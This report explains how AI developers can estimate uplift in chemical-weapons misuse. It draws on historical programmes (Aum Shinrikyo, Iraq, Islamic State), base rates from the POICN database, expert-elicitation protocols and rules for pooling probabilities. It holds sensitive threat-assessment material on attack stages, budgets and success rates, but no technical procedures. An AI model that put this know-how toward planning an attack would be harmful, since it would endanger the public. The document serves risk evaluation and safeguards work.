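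The figures for the Islamic State come from UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that payroll records list more than 1,000 people in weapons production of all kinds, and that the group advertised abroad for scientists and technical experts. UNITAD called the chemical programme "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far". A constant monthly budget would have totalled at least $42 million over the full three and a half years, but that also paid for conventional weapons and ammunition, so the chemical share could have been small. The group also had extra funds for raw materials.

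The Islamic State is a difficult case for judging what non-state groups can do, because for more than three years it ran a territory with a payroll, a self-styled defence department and a captured university. In Zhang's scheme, its organisation and infrastructure place it near the state programme, but it lacked a state's security because several armies were trying to destroy it.

Being a state is not enough to produce chemical weapons, as Iraq's early failures show. NTI describes failed attempts to make small quantities of agent in the 1960s. The intelligence service then took over and founded a research institute in 1974, but the institute had also failed by 1978, partly because of extensive mismanagement. In June 1981, the year after war with Iran began, the government founded a new project inside the Ministry of Defence. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission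 (UNMOVIC) found that chemical weapons became a top priority for the state body in charge of them, with "an extraordinary degree of authority". Iraq declared that its forces used some 101,000 filled munitions between 1981 and 1988 (UNMOVIC, 2004).

This before-and-after comparison is more informative than one between Iraq and Aum, because the country and its government stayed largely the same. It suggests that Iraq lacked competent management and political priority in the 1970s. But the war changed several things at once, including the budget and the military's need for the weapons, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

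Outside interference also came late. The UN Secretary-General sent missions between 1984 and 1988 to investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War, but UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) dates the first UN chemical inspection to June 1991, after the Gulf War. Aum also faced little interference, though on a smaller scale. It had legal status as a religious organisation, and the police first raided its main compound two days after the Tokyo attack.

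All three programmes had trained people, substantial funds, somewhere to work and years without being shut down, so it is hard to tell which of these an actor could do without. An analyst would need cases that differ in one resource at a time, such as a group with a good chemist and plenty of time but little money. Public evidence on such groups is thin, partly because they attract less investigation when they fail.

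### What Aum spent and what a weapon costs

The Council on Foreign Relations puts Aum's spending at $30 million, less than half of Zhang's figure of $69 million. Zhang's figure is in 2026 dollars and comes from *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016). Inflation may explain most of the gap, because US prices have slightly more than doubled since the early 1990s, so $30 million then would be worth roughly $65 million to $70 million now. Both figures may come from the same estimate.

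Estimates of Aum's spending could still differ after adjusting for inflation. Aum also worked on nuclear and biological weapons, so an analyst has to decide how much of the cost of shared buildings, equipment and staff to assign to chemical weapons. Members of a religious group may work for little or no pay, so a total based on payments would be lower than one that valued their labour at market wages. The group spent mostly in yen, which rose by roughly half against the dollar between 1990 and 1995, so a dollar total depends on which year's exchange rate the analyst uses. Zhang adds that expensive operations are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct.

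Even an exact total would not show what a chemical weapon has to cost. What a programme spends can be divided as follows:

observed spending = minimum cost + waste + spending on other aims

A programme that learns as it goes can waste a lot of resources. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. That finding concerns biology, but a group that persists through failures in one programme may well do so in another. A better-managed group might have reached the same result with far fewer resources.

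A successful attack sets an upper limit on the minimum cost of an attack of that size. If Aum spent $69 million and carried out the Tokyo attack, then a similar attack need not cost more than $69 million and might cost far less, at least for a group with Aum's other resources in the conditions of the time. The total doesn't set a limit for the much larger attack Aum wanted, because the group never achieved one.

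Failures do not establish the minimum resources needed either. Iraq's early programme failed despite government backing, but that does not mean a chemical weapon needs more than a government's budget. An evaluator who treated Aum's spending as the minimum would dismiss the well-resourced team in Anthropic's policy, whose example budget is in the millions, without evidence that such a team would fail.

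### The POICN counts

A few detailed cases can show what is possible, but they cannot give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Estimating one requires a list that includes minor and unsuccessful plots. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) criticised the field's reliance on a handful of prominent cases and introduced a database of 517 events to correct this. START, the Maryland consortium that maintains the database, says on its project page, *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, that it covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", which are too vague to count as plots.

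Gupta and colleagues, among them Ackerman, used POICN to count chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. They left out proto-plots, and also cases in which someone held a weapon only to threaten others with it. Of the 387 plots that remained, 214 led to the use of an agent and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. The three numbers give two different base rates for a mass-casualty attack:

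P(100+ casualties | intent) = P(use | intent) × P(100+ casualties | use)

11/387 = 214/387 × 11/214

2.8% ≈ 55.3% × 5.1%

The lower figure, about 3%, applies to a group that has decided to attack but may still be arrested, give up or fail to obtain an agent, while the higher figure, about 5%, applies to a group that has already used its agent. An evaluator who confuses the two will misjudge the risk by nearly a factor of two. Gupta and colleagues use the 3% figure and the 55% rate of use to set thresholds for judging a model.

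The 5% figure is based on only 11 events. If the 214 uses were independent trials, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 9%. The true uncertainty is wider because a few groups carried out many of the attacks, so the uses were not independent.

The counts are also hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues list 387 chemical, 89 biological and 42 radiological plots, which add up to 518. The version of POICN they cite has only 517 events, and they excluded some of those. They may have counted plots involving two kinds of agent twice, or used a later update. Binder's successor database, which has 593 events up to 2024, has a similar rate of use. About 456 of its events involved a chemical agent, and about 237 of those (52%) were attacks or attempted attacks.

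"Casualties" in these counts includes the injured. The Islamic State's attack on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 injured thousands and killed two children. The successor database records 546 known deaths from all 284 chemical, biological and radiological attacks, fewer than two per attack. A base rate for attacks with 100 deaths would be much lower than 3%, so an evaluator who reads "mass casualty" as "mass death" will overstate how often non-state groups have killed that many people.

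### Events the counts miss or mix together

A group that tries to make an agent, fails and tells nobody does not appear in any database. POICN and its successor rely entirely on public sources, so they mostly record plots that ended in an attack, an arrest or a trial. Binder knows of 32 plots that the participants abandoned, 12 of them for plots with conventional weapons, and suspects that many other conventional attackers first considered chemical or similar weapons. Hidden failures would make the true success rate lower than 3%.

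Successes can go unrecorded too, particularly in wars. UNITAD confirmed 13 Islamic State attacks and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2024) concluded only in February 2024 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Islamic State had attacked the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. States can also hide a great deal. The United Nations reported in 2026 that an OPCW team had found a "significant amount" of undeclared chemical weapons and related material in Syria. The team also found rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack.

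Injury counts are even less certain. The number of injured is unknown for 38 of the attacks in the successor database. Its total of at least 5,845 injured conflicts with other figures in this section. If more than 5,500 of those people were injured in Tokyo, fewer than 350 were injured in all the other attacks, yet the UN reports thousands injured at Taza Khurmatu alone. The compilers must have used a lower figure for at least one of the two attacks. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, which analyses a different database covering 1970 to 2018, counts 13,361 injuries from 347 chemical attacks. The longer period may explain part of the difference, but inclusion rules and injury definitions probably matter too.

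The next table shows how much such gaps could change the base rate per plot. The numbers of missing cases in the last two rows are invented.

| Assumption | Calculation | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The published counts are complete | 11 / 387 | 2.8% |
| As many failed plots went unrecorded as were recorded | 11 / 774 | 1.4% |
| Ten more recorded attacks passed 100 casualties | 21 / 387 | 5.4% |

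Breiger (2016), discussing the reliability of POICN, agrees that analysts must tell policymakers when different assumptions for filling gaps lead to different conclusions. If a figure varies between 1% and 5% depending on those assumptions, this means giving the range and the reason for it.

Complete records would still pool very different actors. Binder finds that the vast majority of ideologically motivated actors, including those who carried out attacks, had little technical ability or experience. Suppose that 350 of the 387 plots were crude and produced one mass-casualty attack, while the other 37 were serious and produced ten. The rates would be 0.3% and 27%, and the pooled rate of 3% would be wrong for both groups. This split is invented, but it shows why a base rate for all plotters is a poor estimate for an expert-backed team.

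The available data are too incomplete to sort the cases by resource baseline. A companion database covers 541 individuals, including criminals, but gives no educational background for 393 of them. Of the remaining 148, 54 (over a third) had some postgraduate education. The share among all 541 is probably lower, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's education when it is impressive. Binder's finding that most actors lacked skill therefore rests on incomplete evidence, though it fits the small number of deaths in most attacks.

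Past attackers differed in their circumstances as well as their skill. At least 43% of the recorded attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, and Binder argues that researchers have wrongly treated insurgents and terrorists as the same. Insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work than a group hiding from the police. The database also includes groups that received materials or training from a state, provided the state did not direct their operations, so a successful "non-state" attack may still have had a state's help. An evaluator assessing a secret group in a peaceful country should give the insurgents' attacks less weight.

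A rate per plot can also understate the risk from a persistent group. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of causing 100 casualties, a group that made thirteen attacks would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of doing so at least once. Real attacks are not independent, since a group may improve with practice or repeat the same mistake. But much of the danger lies with the few groups that can keep trying. Binder traces the three main surges of attacks to Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State.

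Conditions have changed since most of these events. Binder expects industrialisation and globalisation to give more groups access to technical resources and trained people, and judges that insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past forty years. But ideologically motivated events have generally become less frequent since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Better policing, the defeat of the Islamic State or a preference for simpler weapons may explain part of the decline. If the decline reflects a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability, the low numbers are weak evidence of what a motivated group could do.

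The version of POICN that Binder and Ackerman described ends in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so its base rates reflect what actors achieved with the books, search engines and colleagues then available. These rates can help estimate the second term in the uplift formula, the chance of success without the model, though only for an outdated baseline, and they provide no information about the first term, the chance of success with a model.

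### What one non-state success proves

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only states can carry out a chemical attack. Aum is a better counterexample than the Islamic State because Aum governed no territory, while someone defending the claim could call the Islamic State a de facto state.

Aum's attacks refute the claim that only states can carry out chemical attacks, but only for attacks of that size. Neither Aum nor the Islamic State disproves the narrower claim that only states can kill thousands of people with chemical weapons. Iraq's programme used chemical munitions on a scale that no non-state group has approached.

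Aum's success shows that a group with tens of millions of dollars, trained scientists and several years without a police raid can succeed, but not that small groups usually do. A team with one chemist, $200,000 and six months differs from Aum in all these respects. Classing both as "non-state actors" doesn't justify applying the evidence about Aum to that team.

The lack of a comparable success by a small team is only weak evidence that such a team would fail. If small expert-backed teams had made ten serious attempts and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt by the usual statistical standard, because that rate would produce ten failures in a row about one time in twenty. With three failed attempts, the rate could be as high as 63%. The historical cases give firm grounds for taking a rich, patient and undisturbed group seriously, but they leave the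 smaller team's chance of success largely undetermined. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on what specialists believe would stop the smaller team.

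## How experts are asked what is difficult

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities or ratings from specialists. Evaluators need it when there are few historical cases, as with small expert-backed teams. But even a carefully run elicitation can give poor answers if the wrong people take part or if they have different threat actors in mind.

### Which experts can judge which obstacles

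Research chemists can say whether a model's explanation is correct and where laboratory work tends to go wrong. Few have worked on weapons, so they have to guess about scale and delivery. Former weapons-programme staff and inspectors have seen how far a laboratory result is from a usable weapon. But most of their experience is with state programmes, and some of it is decades old, so they may assume a staff and budget that a small group lacks. Specialists in terrorism and policing know how groups recruit, raise money, fall out and get caught, but cannot judge the chemistry.

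A panel of laboratory scientists would miss several obstacles. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, as saying that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. The gap probably matters more in chemistry, where quantity and delivery limit the harm. The article also quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University as saying that people with the skills for such an attack don't necessarily want to carry one out. Evaluators should therefore not ask chemists about intent. They should either ask terrorism specialists about it separately or assume that the actor intends harm and state that assumption.

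Choosing individuals is harder than choosing fields. Organisers often go by years of experience, recommendations from colleagues or self-assessed expertise. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) reports that none of these correlates with performance on relevant, uncertain questions, and calls relying on a single expert "a terrible idea". However, *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) found that a group's combined ratings of its own competence on a question gave a meaningful estimate of how accurate its answer was. Both findings could hold if people know which questions they find hard but not how they compare with their colleagues. In that case, an organiser could use self-ratings to decide which group answers to trust, but not whom to invite.

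### What "easy" takes for granted

A chemist who calls a procedure easy may mean that a graduate student could do it within two weeks in a stocked laboratory, with instruments to check the result and a colleague to ask if it failed. Danzig's remark that Aum's chemical work is familiar to people who are "appropriately trained" is similarly conditional. If evaluators record only the word "easy", they lose these conditions and may assume the procedure is easy for a novice too.

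The best evidence that specialists misjudge novices comes from biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial before the result was known. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some using only the internet and others also using language models. The organisers supplied the materials but few instructions.

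| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share completing all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly outside the field in question. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the unaided novices by a factor of more than four. This was a larger mistake than any they made about the benefit of the models. Their medians for novices with and without the models were 10 percentage points apart, compared with 15 for the whole sample.

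This result is tentative because it rests on only 17 virologists. The differences between groups were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the virologists came last in more than three-quarters of the simulated resamples. The virologists may also have misjudged the time limit or the sparse instructions rather than the novices' skill. The percentages can't be assumed to hold in chemistry, but experts outside biology can also forget how much they had to learn, which is the likely cause of the error.

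Professional habits can also lead an expert to overestimate a task's difficulty. A chemist may call a task infeasible because it could not meet a respectable laboratory's safety and quality standards, which an attacker might ignore.

### A sound protocol, step by step

Organisers can avoid much of this confusion by specifying the actor's resources before asking experts for their judgement. If they ask only "Could a small group do this?", each expert has to imagine the group. A better question specifies, for example, four people, one of them a trained chemist, with $200,000, six months and no government protection. It also includes the comparison baseline, such as web search and the open models of a given year.

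Next they define a successful attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attack. The chemical attacks by insurgents in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 would meet a broad definition, but not one that required hundreds of deaths. For a chemical evaluation, the definition should state the number of casualties, whether they include the injured, and the deadline.

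The organisers then split the task into broad stages, such as planning, obtaining materials, producing enough, and delivery, and treat discovery by the police as a risk at every stage. This lets each specialist answer for the stages they know. It also shows where experts disagree, since two who both put the overall chance of success at 5% may have different obstacles in mind.

Experts need to see the evidence and practise before they answer. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) recommends giving them a dossier of the relevant evidence because people overestimate the probability of events they can easily recall. For chemical terrorism, nearly everyone will recall Aum Shinrikyo, so the dossier should also include the many plots that achieved little. Experts need practice because they rarely express what they know as probabilities. When the European Food Safety Authority first ran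 an elicitation by email, the answers showed that experts had either not read the written instructions or not fully understood them.

Each expert then answers privately. For each stage, they give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to set their range too close to it. Asking about frequencies can make the actor more concrete: "Of a hundred teams like this one, how many would get past this stage?"

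Experts answer each question twice, once for the team without the model and once for the team with it. The difference between the two answers is the expert's estimate of uplift, but it may be too small if the first answer anchors the second. To check for this, organisers can give half the panel the questions in the opposite order, although a panel of six would reveal only a large effect. Experts also need to see the model's test results or sample answers, or they will base their estimates on their own impression of AI.

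The experts see one another's figures and reasons only after each has answered. A facilitator can then ask whether a disagreement is about the facts or the question. If one expert assumed the team already had a workplace and another assumed it had to find one, the organisers need to clarify the description rather than average the answers. After the discussion, everyone answers again.

### The Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework

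Established protocols carry out these steps differently, mainly because their designers disagree about whether experts should talk to one another.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts that in their experiment at RAND, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after further rounds the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

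That is an impressive convergence, but nobody could check whether the final range was right. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers usually shrinks from round to round. A narrower spread is valuable only if the answers also move towards the truth. *The Delphi Method* reports experiments that Dalkey ran at RAND in the spring and summer of 1968 to test this. Fourteen groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. Anonymous feedback made the groups' answers more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. But the students were estimating facts that someone could look up, so the results may not hold for specialists judging a weapons project that has never happened.

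*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires, in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's answers have to defend or reconsider them. This can bring out knowledge that only one person has, but it also means that a former inspector who alone understands an obstacle has to justify an unusual answer, while people who share a common mistake do not. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND also published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

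The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the private answers but adds a real discussion. As Hemming and Burgman describe it, a diverse group investigates the question, and each member gives a private estimate with a range. The members see how their answers compare, discuss them with a facilitator and give a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. Hemming and Burgman, who helped develop the protocol, report that the steps improved both best estimates and ranges when experts answered questions in their own fields in tests. IDEA's main tests used questions whose answers became known, which will seldom be true of questions about chemical attacks.

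The Sheffield framework, SHELF, also begins with private judgements but ends with a joint one. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes a group that shares information under a facilitator's guidance to reach a consensus. O'Hagan, who helped develop the framework, explains that the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer might believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. O'Hagan has never known a group fail to agree in this way, which may show that the approach works, but a group under pressure to finish would also agree.

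| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Through the organiser only | Discussion, in person or remote | Discussion, ideally in one room |
| First answers | Private | Private | Private |
| Last answers | Private | Private | Joint |
| Result | A statistic such as the median | A mathematical combination | A distribution the group accepts |
| Main weakness | Little chance to question reasons | Result depends on the formula chosen | Dominant members and groupthink |

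O'Hagan says nobody can show which leading protocol is most accurate, because a fair comparison would need many real experts and many questions with known answers. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions because no prescriptive guidance was available. For chemical misuse, IDEA has the advantage that every expert gives a private final answer. If the chemists on a panel still say 40% after the discussion and the inspectors still say 2%, the evaluator can see the disagreement and decide how to deal with it.

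The quality of the facilitator may matter more than the choice of protocol. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's skill as important to a Sheffield workshop as the experts' own knowledge. According to the SHELF website, however, an untrained facilitator could run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully. O'Hagan's view seems safer when the subject is contentious and the participants have strong personalities.

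### Multiplying the stages

Once the experts have given a probability for each stage, the evaluator has to combine the stages into an overall chance of success. If they are independent, so that passing one makes passing another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 70% each, it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An expert who answers 70% at every stage when the true figure is 50% therefore overstates the overall chance more than fivefold, even though each 20-point gap might look like a reasonable difference of opinion on its own.

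By the same arithmetic, a model that raises one stage from 50% to 70% and leaves the other four at 50% increases the overall chance from 3.1% to 4.4%. If it raises all five to 70%, the overall chance is 17%. A model that gives excellent explanations but doesn't help with materials or delivery cannot have that effect.

Real stages are rarely independent, because a capable team tends to do well at most of them. Suppose half of all teams have a 90% chance at every stage and the other half have a 10% chance. An expert asked about the average team would correctly say 50% for each stage. But the overall success rate is about 30%, because nearly all the successes come from the capable half.

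| Assumption about the stages | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Five independent stages at 50% | 3.1% |
| Five independent stages at 70% | 16.8% |
| Half the teams at 90% for each of five stages, half at 10% | 29.5% |
| Five stages at 50% that every team either passes or fails together | 50% |
| Ten independent stages at 70% | 2.8% |

Correlation can also lower the combined probability. A group that produces more has to buy more and involve more people, which may make discovery more likely. If half of all teams produce enough, half escape discovery, and the two are independent, 25% do both. If only 30% of the teams that produce enough escape discovery, 15% do both.

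Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by asking about each stage on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded, for example, "Given that this team has obtained what it needs, how likely is it to produce enough?" The answers can then be multiplied even if the stages are correlated. O'Hagan warns that people find such conditional questions appreciably harder and that almost no research shows which forms they answer reliably. Describing the actor in more detail also helps, because much of the correlation in the example above comes from mixing capable and incapable teams and disappears if experts judge the two separately.

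The last row of the table shows that the overall estimate can also depend on how many stages the project is divided into. If experts answer "about 70%" for each stage, the same project gets an overall probability of 17% with five stages but 3% with ten. Experts should give higher figures for smaller stages, but they may not adjust enough. Organisers can check for this by also asking for the overall probability directly.

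Retries also raise a team's chance of success. A team with a 50% chance per attempt and time for three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of passing a stage, and a 51% chance of passing five such stages. The question should therefore cover success within the actor's whole time horizon. A vague label such as "well-resourced" is so damaging in an elicitation partly because money and time largely determine how many times a team can retry.

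Righetti's model of biological attacks by individuals or very small groups estimates, in stages, how many people of each type exist, how many could do the laboratory work, how many would try and how many the authorities would stop. Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could do the laboratory work, against 1% of science graduates and 0.1% of everyone else. In a scenario with much more capable AI, these figures rise to 40%, 11% and 1%. Doctorate-holders gain the most in percentage points, but science graduates gain the most proportionally.

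Righetti estimates the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% at baseline (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% in the AI scenario (0.15% to 13%). The ranges overlap considerably. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimates were 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario. Their closeness to Righetti's estimates is reassuring, although reviewers who have seen an author's figures may stay near them. None of these numbers applies to chemistry, but an evaluator of chemical misuse could use the same structure, with separate estimates for each type of actor.

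### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran one of the best-documented elicitations on AI and weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 59% of the experts had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work and 78% had doctorates. The experts came from leading laboratories, professional networks, workshops and think tanks.

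Experts in the survey estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how it would change under thirteen scenarios for AI capability and under various safeguards. The median estimate was 0.3% without any condition. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a living influenza virus. The latter estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and gene-synthesis companies had to screen their customers and orders.

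Two of these answers seem inconsistent. A model that enables half of all non-experts to do the work seems far more alarming than one that gets a high test score, yet the median answer for it was slightly lower. The experts may have thought that such a capable model would help trained people as well, or the difference may be noise. Either way, a panel can give plausible answers to individual questions that are not consistent with each other.

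Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Experts on a hazard may not be experts on AI, so an evaluator should tell a panel what a model can do and ask only what would follow from that capability.

Experts disagree widely, which the median does not show. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median for a similar event was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. That survey counted accidents as well as attacks, so its baseline does not measure misuse alone. It also took place after a model had passed the virology test, yet its median was well below the 1.5% that the earlier panel had forecast if that happened. The panels and the exact questions differed, but the gap is a reason not to assume that experts will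 stand by a conditional forecast once the condition is met.

Parry and colleagues then showed the respondents the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the spread narrowed considerably. Since the respondents saw both the results and the forecasts, nobody can tell how much each influenced their answers.

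For chemistry, the design of these surveys is more useful than their figures, which concern epidemics. The virology test and gene-synthesis screening have no direct chemical equivalents. The survey asked about the total risk from all actors, so its medians can't be used to compare an expert-backed team with a novice. A chemical version would need to specify the actor, make its forecasts conditional on a chemistry test result, and ask about production and delivery at scale. Like the existing surveys, it could also ask experts to predict the result of a trial that will soon report, to check how well they judge the assumed actor's abilities.

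### How expert judgement goes wrong

A number in the question can shift the answer. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 course participants how likely it was that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 2 million, and how likely it was that it exceeded 8 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both. A question such as "Is the team's chance of success above 10%?" could have the same effect, so organisers should let experts give their own figures before mentioning a policy's threshold.

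Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's "95%" ranges contained the true value. One reason is that people don't distinguish well between degrees of near-certainty. When O'Hagan asked another group for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, their average answer was about 90 minutes, whether they were asked to be 95% confident or "almost sure". This is a serious problem for chemical misuse, where the probabilities are small and the difference between 1% and 0.1% could decide how a developer releases a model.

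Incentives can distort judgement in either direction. O'Hagan notes that experts may give narrow ranges to show their expertise, or wide ones if they fear the consequences of a mistake. A former official may prefer to overstate a threat, because the public remembers a missed attack longer than a false alarm. A consultant who hopes for more work from an AI developer may understate it. Organisers can at least record who pays each expert and keep individual answers anonymous, so nobody has to defend a figure to an employer.

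Anonymity is difficult to preserve when few people qualify. Detailed questions about chemical weapons may require security clearance, and cleared specialists often know one another, so they may recognise a colleague from the argument alone. They may also have learned from the same programmes and make the same mistakes, so asking six of them may provide much less information than asking six independent experts. The panel of three that judged Claude Mythos 5.1 was smaller than the four to eight experts O'Hagan recommends for a workshop. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error was still falling when groups reached 29 members. Evaluators can enlarge the pool by asking uncleared experts the questions that need no secret knowledge, such as how well novices learn ordinary laboratory skills and how groups avoid the police.

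Secrecy also hides the reasons behind the figures. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, did not ask for written reasons for forecasts about catastrophic pathogens because the reasons might have been hazardous. That was sensible, but it meant nobody could check whether a forecast rested on good evidence or on a misunderstanding. Reasons can go unrecorded even without secrecy. In a published Sheffield workshop on long-term illness, the experts settled on a probability that looked too low given their earlier private answers. O'Hagan, who ran the workshop, questioned the figure and heard their reasons but left the exchange out of the record. He admits that readers will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

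A developer can safely publish the description of the actor, the exact questions, the spread of answers before and after discussion, and the broad obstacle that each anonymous expert considered decisive. Cleared reviewers who were not on the original panel can examine the unpublished technical reasons and report whether those reasons support the figures.

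## How conflicting expert judgements are combined

Experts often still disagree when an elicitation ends, and the evaluator may need a single figure to compare with a limit set in advance. Several formulas can combine the experts' probabilities into one, but their results can differ so much that the choice of formula sometimes determines whether a model is judged to exceed the limit.

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that the same expert-backed team would succeed with the model's help, and their estimates are 2%, 5% and 40%. The developer has decided to add safeguards if the chance is above 10%.

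### The median, the linear average and the geometric mean of odds

To find the median, the evaluator puts the answers in order and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. The linear average is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The evaluator converts each answer to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root, then converts the result back to a probability:

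oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

p = O / (1 + O)

The three experts' odds are about 0.020, 0.053 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is about 0.089, which converts to a probability of 8%. The table shows this result beside the other two, and shows what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Answers of 2%, 5% and 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.02% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
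|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| Linear average | 16% | 15% | 32% |

With the original answers, only the linear average is above the 10% limit. A developer who had already seen the answers could pick whichever rule gave the verdict they wanted, so the evaluator should name the rule before the elicitation starts.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the linear average with a simpler case in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% and the linear average gives 5.5%. If the evaluator thinks one expert is right but has no idea which, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the overall probability is the linear average.

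When experts agree on how much new evidence changes the odds, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they update before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose the three experts agree that a new version of the model triples the team's odds of success. The linear average gives 29% if each expert updates first, but 36% if the evaluator averages first and then triples the odds. The geometric mean gives 21% in either order. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a related limit of the linear average. When experts start from the same initial probabilities, a linear average that gives every expert some weight cannot, except in trivial cases, match the conclusion of an observer who treats their opinions as evidence.

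The geometric mean of odds has usually scored a little better than the linear average on forecasting questions whose answers later became known. But those questions often had dozens of forecasters, and a chemical panel may have three. The geometric mean also depends heavily on very small probabilities, which people state unreliably. On a panel of three, an expert who writes 0.02% instead of 2% cuts the result by more than three-quarters, and one who writes 0% reduces it to zero whatever the others say.

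The median avoids that problem, but it hardly changes when only one expert sees a danger. In the example, the median would be 5% whether the most worried expert answered 41% or 99%.

### Cooke's performance-weighted pool

These three rules treat every expert alike. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke describe the method in *Expert Elicitation* (2018).

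For each test question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value for some quantity. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one. These values create four intervals, into which the true answers should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score, *C*, measures how well the actual shares match:

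T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / eₖ)

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

*N* is the number of test questions, *sₖ* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, and *eₖ* is the share that should have. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which is roughly how *T* would vary by chance alone. *C* is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the idea with a simpler check, which counts how many true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would miss one on average, three or more about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.

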